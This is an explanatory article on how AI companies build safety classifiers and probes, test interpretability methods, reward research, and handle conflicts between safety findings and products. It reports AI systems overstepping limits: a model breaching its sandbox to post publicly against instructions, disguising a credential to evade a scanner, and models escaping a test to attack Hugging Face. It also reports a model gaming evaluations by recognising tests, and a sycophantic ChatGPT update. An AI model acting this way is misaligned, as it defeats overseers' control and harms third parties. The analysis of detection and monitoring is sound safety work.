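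Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which needs far less computation. The paper's example is an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 internal signals in each. A probe that reads them all needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision depends on both scores.

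| System | Relative computing overhead | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for the whole exchange** | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| **Small classifier, then a larger one** | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then a larger classifier** | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

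The researchers measured the final system's refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard records what it would have blocked without blocking it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 would add about 1% to the cost. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model.

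Anthropic also describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%. This overstates the new design's contribution, because a version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues evaluated it. Most of the fall must therefore have come from other changes, such as different training data or thresholds. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The fall in computation is better evidence for the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues measured all four systems on the same scale. The evidence on attacks is weaker. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the oldest system, but only two, five and one in the others, which is too few to rank those three with confidence.

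Even this improved system, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, would refuse 5,000 of the imaginary service's 10 million daily requests. At most 100 of those would be harmful, so the system would refuse at least 49 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether their two kinds of check made different mistakes. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. This helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked so well. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the average may again understate the effect on scientists.

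Anthropic's researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks and accepted that attackers might still get some harmful answers. The 2025 tests used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that use tools. The researchers had also tried training the model itself to resist attacks, but what it learned in ordinary text didn't reliably carry over to code. The company had good reason to choose a filter outside the model, since it was more flexible and easier to deploy, and such safeguards are now a condition of launch. It is still unclear whether a model can learn to refuse reliably without a filter.

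### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's researchers worked on cyberattacks, where harmless requests can look almost identical to harmful ones. A programmer looking for weaknesses in her own code may ask the same question as someone planning to break into it.

As a language model reads a token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the token a score. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. The probe then averages the scores of all the tokens in the prompt and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same job.

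Probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones, largely because they averaged scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that each score 10. If the rest of the prompt is 100 ordinary tokens that each score −1, the average is 4.5. If the rest is 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is almost −1, about the same as for a harmless prompt. An "attention" probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, had a similar problem.

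The researchers redesigned the attention probe to average scores within windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. A short harmful passage then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. But a long harmless prompt now has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm, and some related designs raised false alarms constantly.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
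|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple averaging probe** | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| **Attention probe** | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| **Attention probe trained on long prompts** | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| **Highest single-token scores (one version)** | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| **Highest ten-token window (chosen design)** | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier** | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. So the researchers looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs, and the best probe it found did about as well as theirs.

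The weighted error in the table reflects a judgement about the product. The researchers gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. With those earlier weights, the chosen design missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, but its weighted error was 0.9% instead of 2.6% because missed attacks barely affected the score. The researchers changed the weight when they saw how many attacks the probes were missing.

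Even the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. If all requests to the imaginary service were like these, it would have 70,000 false alarms a day. So the researchers combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With fewer than 10% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty in these results is large, so the saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic's system is more cautious about refusing, because its probe can't block a request without the larger classifier's score.

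These findings informed the design of the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, so they don't show how often the deployed probes make mistakes. Putting the probes into Gemini also took more people than the research did. The paper has seven authors, who thank 15 people from the group that added probes to the product.

A standard benchmark could easily have led the team to choose the wrong probe. On public datasets whose training and test examples were similar, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other design. Its weakness appeared only when they tested it on prompts as long as those Gemini accepts.

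They left other problems unsolved. They studied only what users send to the model and left screening its answers for later work. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and the new methods did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The researchers also didn't require an explanation of what the probe had learned, which fits a wider shift in interpretability towards practical tasks. A product can use a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones even if nobody knows why it works. But when a new version of Gemini or a new kind of conversation makes the probe fail, the people maintaining it may need that explanation to repair it.

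## Does a researcher's success mean a paper or a change to the product?

The researchers who developed the Gemini probes produced both a paper and a change to the product. Many projects produce only one, and different people reward each.

### Two ways to earn credit

Other researchers reward papers by citing them and building on their results. They give most of the credit to whoever published a result first, so scientists have good reason to disclose their findings quickly. Authors can take the reputation they earn to another employer. A product group rewards launches and measured improvements, such as fewer false refusals with the same level of protection. This credit may lead to a promotion, but people outside the company may never learn who earned it.

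Research that does well as a paper can do badly as product work, and vice versa. For example, proof that a popular technique fails can make a good paper, but it gives a product group nothing to launch.

Companies also use papers to decide whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows people submitting to a leading AI conference for the first time. Because the conference publishes its referees' reports, it could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar careers and ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

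Five years after researchers joined these companies, their publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university jobs. The companies were therefore hiring people partly because they wrote papers, which many of them would stop doing. The six companies include Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, where the pattern may differ.

### The price of freedom to publish

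If scientists value publishing for its own sake, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. Comparing salaries across companies is a poor test of this, because companies that encourage publication may also hire better scientists, who can ask for more. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoided the problem by comparing job offers made to the same person.

Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999. He analyzed 166 research job offers made to 66 people, each of whom had at least two. The average salary was a little over $60,000. Across all the offers, permission to publish was almost unrelated to pay. But when Stern compared each scientist's own offers, those that allowed publication paid about 25% less. A scientist with a $60,000 offer from a company that forbade publication would have given up about $15,000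 a year to work for one that allowed it.

The result held when Stern accounted for promotion prospects, stock options and the type of employer, but it is still fragile. More than 90% of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that didn't. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industrial jobs with different opportunities to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to see it as a burden. More able scientists tended to care more, so a company that saves money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy may get weaker researchers. Scientists who publish to advance science may accept lower pay for years, but those who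 publish to get a better job will eventually want a raise or leave.

Stern's 25% is probably not the right figure for AI researchers today. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. After inflation, the earnings threshold for the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

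These researchers got more money and published less, as Stern's theory predicts. But their work, colleagues and often computing power also changed, so the 63% isn't the price of giving up publication. A safety researcher may also be choosing between two AI companies that both allow some papers and block others, a different choice from the one Stern's biologists faced. And some safety researchers may accept lower pay because they want to prevent harm, whether or not anyone publishes the work. A survey of AI researchers' competing job offers would be a much better guide than any adjustment to Stern's figure.

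### Which papers can leave the company

DeepMind's early premise was that staff would do research without having to make money, according to the technology publication Sifted. In 2022 the company produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers. By 2025, its researchers were finding it harder to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) cites a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

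DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the Financial Times report, quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. DeepMind told the newspaper that its updated policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

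An embargo on a new training method protects an investment, but withholding evidence of a fault is harder to defend. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the newspaper DeepMind had withheld work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Even a six-month delay could make such work much less useful. Fable 5 had a successor within three months, so a study of it embargoed for six months would have appeared after many users had moved on.

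Commercial pressure on DeepMind grew in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July that the company had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures. But DeepMind's safety researchers kept publishing. Their paper on the Gemini probes included the attacks that the probes missed, though these results did little to promote the product. A method for detecting cyberattacks gives a competitor little help in building a better model, so the company had less reason to keep it secret. Readers can't tell from the published papers what reviewers turned down.

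OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Miles Brundage, the former head of its AGI Readiness team, gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for leaving in 2024. A dispute in 2025 concerned research that could embarrass the company without revealing trade secrets.

Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told Wired that frustration over perceived censorship had led at least two team members to leave, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) reports that the company had scaled back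 studies of which jobs were vulnerable to AI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied soon afterwards in a memo to staff that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects". OpenAI continued to pay for economic research. It now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work, and those with university jobs have less to lose if the company dislikes a finding.

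Kwon had a point, because OpenAI, unlike an outside economist, can change its products. But if findings count only when they come with solutions, researchers have a reason to avoid problems that no product change would solve, which could include widespread job losses. The evidence of censorship comes mostly from anonymous sources, and OpenAI didn't block everything. Cunningham, who now measures AI capabilities at the independent evaluator METR, co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT.

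### Testing sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have argued openly about what should count as success. Much of the argument is about sparse autoencoders, which were the focus of Google DeepMind's interpretability work in 2024.

Each number in a model's activations usually contributes to many concepts, which a sparse autoencoder tries to separate. It is a small neural network with a dictionary of patterns, each spread across many of the numbers. It learns to rebuild the activations by adding together a few patterns:

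activations ≈ (*f*₁ × *d*₁) + (*f*₂ × *d*₂) + …

Each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary, and each *f* is that pattern's strength. The method is called sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers look at the texts in which a pattern is strong and guess what it represents, such as legal language or a request for help with a crime.

Researchers often judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few patterns it needed. They could report a better score in a paper without knowing whether the autoencoder had become more useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a practical test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak disguised it.

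The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to pick up accidental features of its training examples. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

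An ordinary probe, which reads the activations directly, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one pattern from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. A detector using about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The probe also got worse when it read the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

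The autoencoder did help in another way, by revealing formatting differences between harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, that a detector could have used to tell them apart. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the probe may have benefited from the autoencoder.

The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep them as a tool. It didn't rely on this test alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that two DeepMind team members co-wrote, found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders, even at finding faults in datasets. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those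 features.

Some researchers think dropping the technique would be an overcorrection. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind results fairly well. The team already knew it wanted to find harmful intent but hadn't known to look for brackets. Testing detection therefore couldn't show how useful the autoencoders were for discovery.

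### Choosing problems by practical tests

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind defended a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now recommends that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and find a task on today's models that can stand in for it. They should try the simplest methods first and develop a new one only if those fail.

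They also limit how long a researcher can freely explore an interesting behaviour, ideally to about two weeks. The researcher then has to look for a task that tests the resulting idea, and should normally move on if none turns up. Looking back at their work on sparse autoencoders, they thought they would have progressed much faster by using practical tasks instead of trying to reconstruct activations more accurately.

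Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found a pattern in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and those found with sparse autoencoders worked no better.

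Steering could also have caused some of the misbehaviour, if the pattern contained something besides awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely but agree that researchers need to check for it. Stand-in tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that recognised only explicit plans to lie could get a perfect score on one and still miss strategic deception.

A practical test of this kind need not involve a product. Preventing a future model from recognising when it is being tested might never improve Gemini for its users, and Nanda and colleagues distinguish their approach from applied work on present-day misuse. They say they have a lot of autonomy and deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google. They would find it hard to say otherwise in public, but researchers outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. In *Interpretability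 Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside the field.

### Usefulness and understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, gave a counterargument a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants knowledge that will carry over to future AI, which may differ greatly from today's models. He argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

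Gao also thinks basic understanding is advancing. In 2022, researchers needed over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does so by training new, small models to be easy to understand, and hasn't yet explained large existing models this way. Every current technique also scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding in Gao's field.

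In a comment on the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo made a more general objection. He doubted that anyone could predict how the most important discoveries would be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

AI itself has smaller examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how researchers in 2013 used a new way of examining image classifiers to find one of the best classifiers then available. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of model. These successes were chosen in hindsight, so a manager can't learn from them how many similar projects failed.

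Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They still expect too many researchers to choose it because it is enjoyable. They also point out that a practical task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it.

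That answers part of Gao's objection. If researchers claim to understand a model, they should usually be able to predict something about it. But a new theory may take years to produce predictions, and a two-week limit could end the work long before it does. The failure of sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent is good evidence against using them for that job today, but much weaker evidence about what researchers might eventually learn by trying to break a model into its parts. A company that can afford several teams should probably let at least one pursue uncertain long-term research, and judge that team by whether its explanations pass stricter tests.

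Publication isn't a reliable measure of understanding either. Nanda and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers, including themselves, prefer fancy techniques to simple ones that work. Gao complains that nobody wants to write papers using stricter tests, because such tests make results look less impressive. A researcher who focuses on publishing papers may therefore neglect both practical use and basic understanding.

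### Work that achieved both

Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined large companies produced more high-impact AI papers, measured by citations, even though they published far fewer papers overall. Their high-impact work in other areas of computer science declined. The rise in influential AI papers suggests that papers and products are not always in conflict, but it doesn't show that the papers improved products.

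Companies can also gain from letting scientists publish. Stern discusses an earlier study in which drug companies that strongly encouraged publication were about 40% more productive in research. He calculated that lower pay could explain around two-fifths of this advantage. If salaries made up two-thirds of research spending and scientists accepted 20% less pay, a company could hire almost 15% more of them. Some of the remaining advantage might come from attracting better scientists. An AI company that spends most of its research budget on computing would save less. If salaries were a fifth of the budget, 20% lower pay would save 4% of it.

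The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 served both purposes. It helped Anthropic examine the model before launch and gave other researchers a method and a warning about their own tests. Yet it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model treat a test as real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a pattern they could test as a defence against jailbreaks.

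Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to good judgement about which questions to pursue. The team was also among the first to study the internals of new frontier models and had access to private training data, so even open-ended exploration was likely to find something important. But a company that gives researchers this access must also let them publish results that make it look bad. The finding about Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed that a perfect score on Anthropic's own tests was falsely reassuring.

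Managers may need to reward useful failures too. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders didn't produce a new product feature, and its main result was disappointing. But it stopped the team from putting more effort into a technique that wasn't working well enough, and it showed that ordinary probes took little compute and were surprisingly good at detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggested that companies could use such probes to monitor frontier models, and within a year Google was using probes in Gemini.

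## What happens when safety findings and product goals conflict?

DeepMind could act fairly easily on its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders because no product depended on the technique. A finding that counts against a product is harder to act on, because the company may have to give up users, revenue or time. OpenAI has described several such decisions in unusual detail, and reporters have interviewed people who were there.

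### The update that flattered users

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checked them. Staff ran automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers talked to each new version, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Staff also ran safety tests, mainly for harm that a malicious user could do. A small number of users then tried each new version in an A/B test, which compares versions by how people rate and use them.

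A version of ChatGPT that OpenAI tested in April 2025, known internally as HH, did well on automated tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily. Return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

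The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more worried about tone and style and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company's own experts warned it, and it launched anyway because the user data looked good.

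OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring an earlier version.

A rating given straight after an answer can easily reward flattery. Someone who asks whether to quit her job and open a café knows at once whether the answer was pleasant, but she may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account explained that staff score a model's answers with several reward signals, whose weights affect what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had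 together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the mistake because it also measured what users liked.

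Besides adding a test for sycophancy, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat faults such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good.
- It would improve its other automated tests and its A/B tests.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
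- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise was the most important. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop launches. Its lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. Product goals influenced the repair as well as the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

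### Users in mental distress

In March 2025, a month before the HH launch, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked staff to investigate. OpenAI was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns but not for psychological distress, so it didn't know how many people were affected.

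Some OpenAI researchers had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, employees argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, told the newspaper that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing answers.

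In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But it was a reason to doubt that frequent visits meant the product was good for people.

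*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI staff then mapped the possible harms and wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad answers. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the wider project by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

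OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat. The company warned that its estimates could change a lot, because small differences in measurement matter when the signs are so rare.

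It then measured how often an updated version of GPT-5 gave answers that fell short of its guides.

| | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers, as judged by clinicians | Good answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis, mania and similar problems** | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| **Emotional reliance** | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

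The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians and the automated tests both used deliberately difficult conversations, so their results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The very high automated scores should be read with some caution because OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model. It may have learned to meet the guides' criteria better than it learned to help people.

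Clinicians agreed on whether to reject an answer only 71–77% of the time. If each had rejected half the answers at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. The project gave OpenAI a usable measure, but experts still often disagreed about which answers should score well. All the figures also describe the chatbot's answers, not whether a distressed person was better off afterwards.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI started sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, which the company said followed safety rules more consistently. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, reminded people to take breaks during long sessions and let parents get alerts if a child seemed to be planning self-harm. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for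 new models.

Researchers outside OpenAI confirmed some of the improvement. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 couldn't recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI worked on this weakness the following year. A separate model now writes short, temporary notes when one conversation contains a warning sign that could matter in another. Clinicians helped decide when to write the notes and how long to use them. OpenAI reported that, in tests where danger emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It also found that users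 had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes in ordinary chats, which gives a product group little reason to resist the safeguard.

Critics object that most of this came late. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with the chatbot before he died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in August. On 2 September, the company announced a 120-day plan for improvements. It had started some of the work before the lawsuit, since its head of safety systems had presented it to staff in June. But serious work still began well after employees first raised the risk.

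Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the danger. They said perhaps 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking and may be vulnerable to constant validation without showing clear symptoms. Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale* reports critics' concern that warnings may not reach people in crisis.

The safer chatbot also conflicted with OpenAI's goals for growth. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In August 2025, the company retired GPT-4o but soon restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits, saying they showed that people found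 ChatGPT useful.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. The company's official reason was falling use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials also said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. Either reason could have been decisive, but OpenAI had much less to lose by retiring the model once so few people used it.

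### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, they found that the model often persisted in unwanted ways too. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

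In one case, staff asked the model to enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it offline, and then posted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

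In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a plan whose steps each looked acceptable. The company's tests before deployment hadn't caught these failures either.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. Staff found that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they trained this model to remember them better. They also built a monitor that follows all of the model's work on a task and can pause the model until the user has checked what it is doing.

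Staff tested the monitor by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity. One of these, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in several weeks.

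The conflict was hard to avoid because the model's persistence was both its fault and its main attraction. A monitor that stops too much work removes that benefit, and OpenAI has kept adjusting its monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The pause itself did relatively little commercial harm because the model had no outside customers. OpenAI doesn't say who ordered the pause, how long it lasted or whether anyone objected.

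### The August 2026 slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. OpenAI hasn't named the unreleased model, and there is no public evidence that it was the long-running model.

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it took security concerns seriously but recognised a need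 to move faster. The newspaper had seen some of the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based only on memories.

On 7 August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its frontier safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

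OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed on 18 August that the slowdown had affected training as well. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

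OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitoring system sends the most serious kind of alarm to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In April 2025, by contrast, doubts about HH didn't stop its launch.

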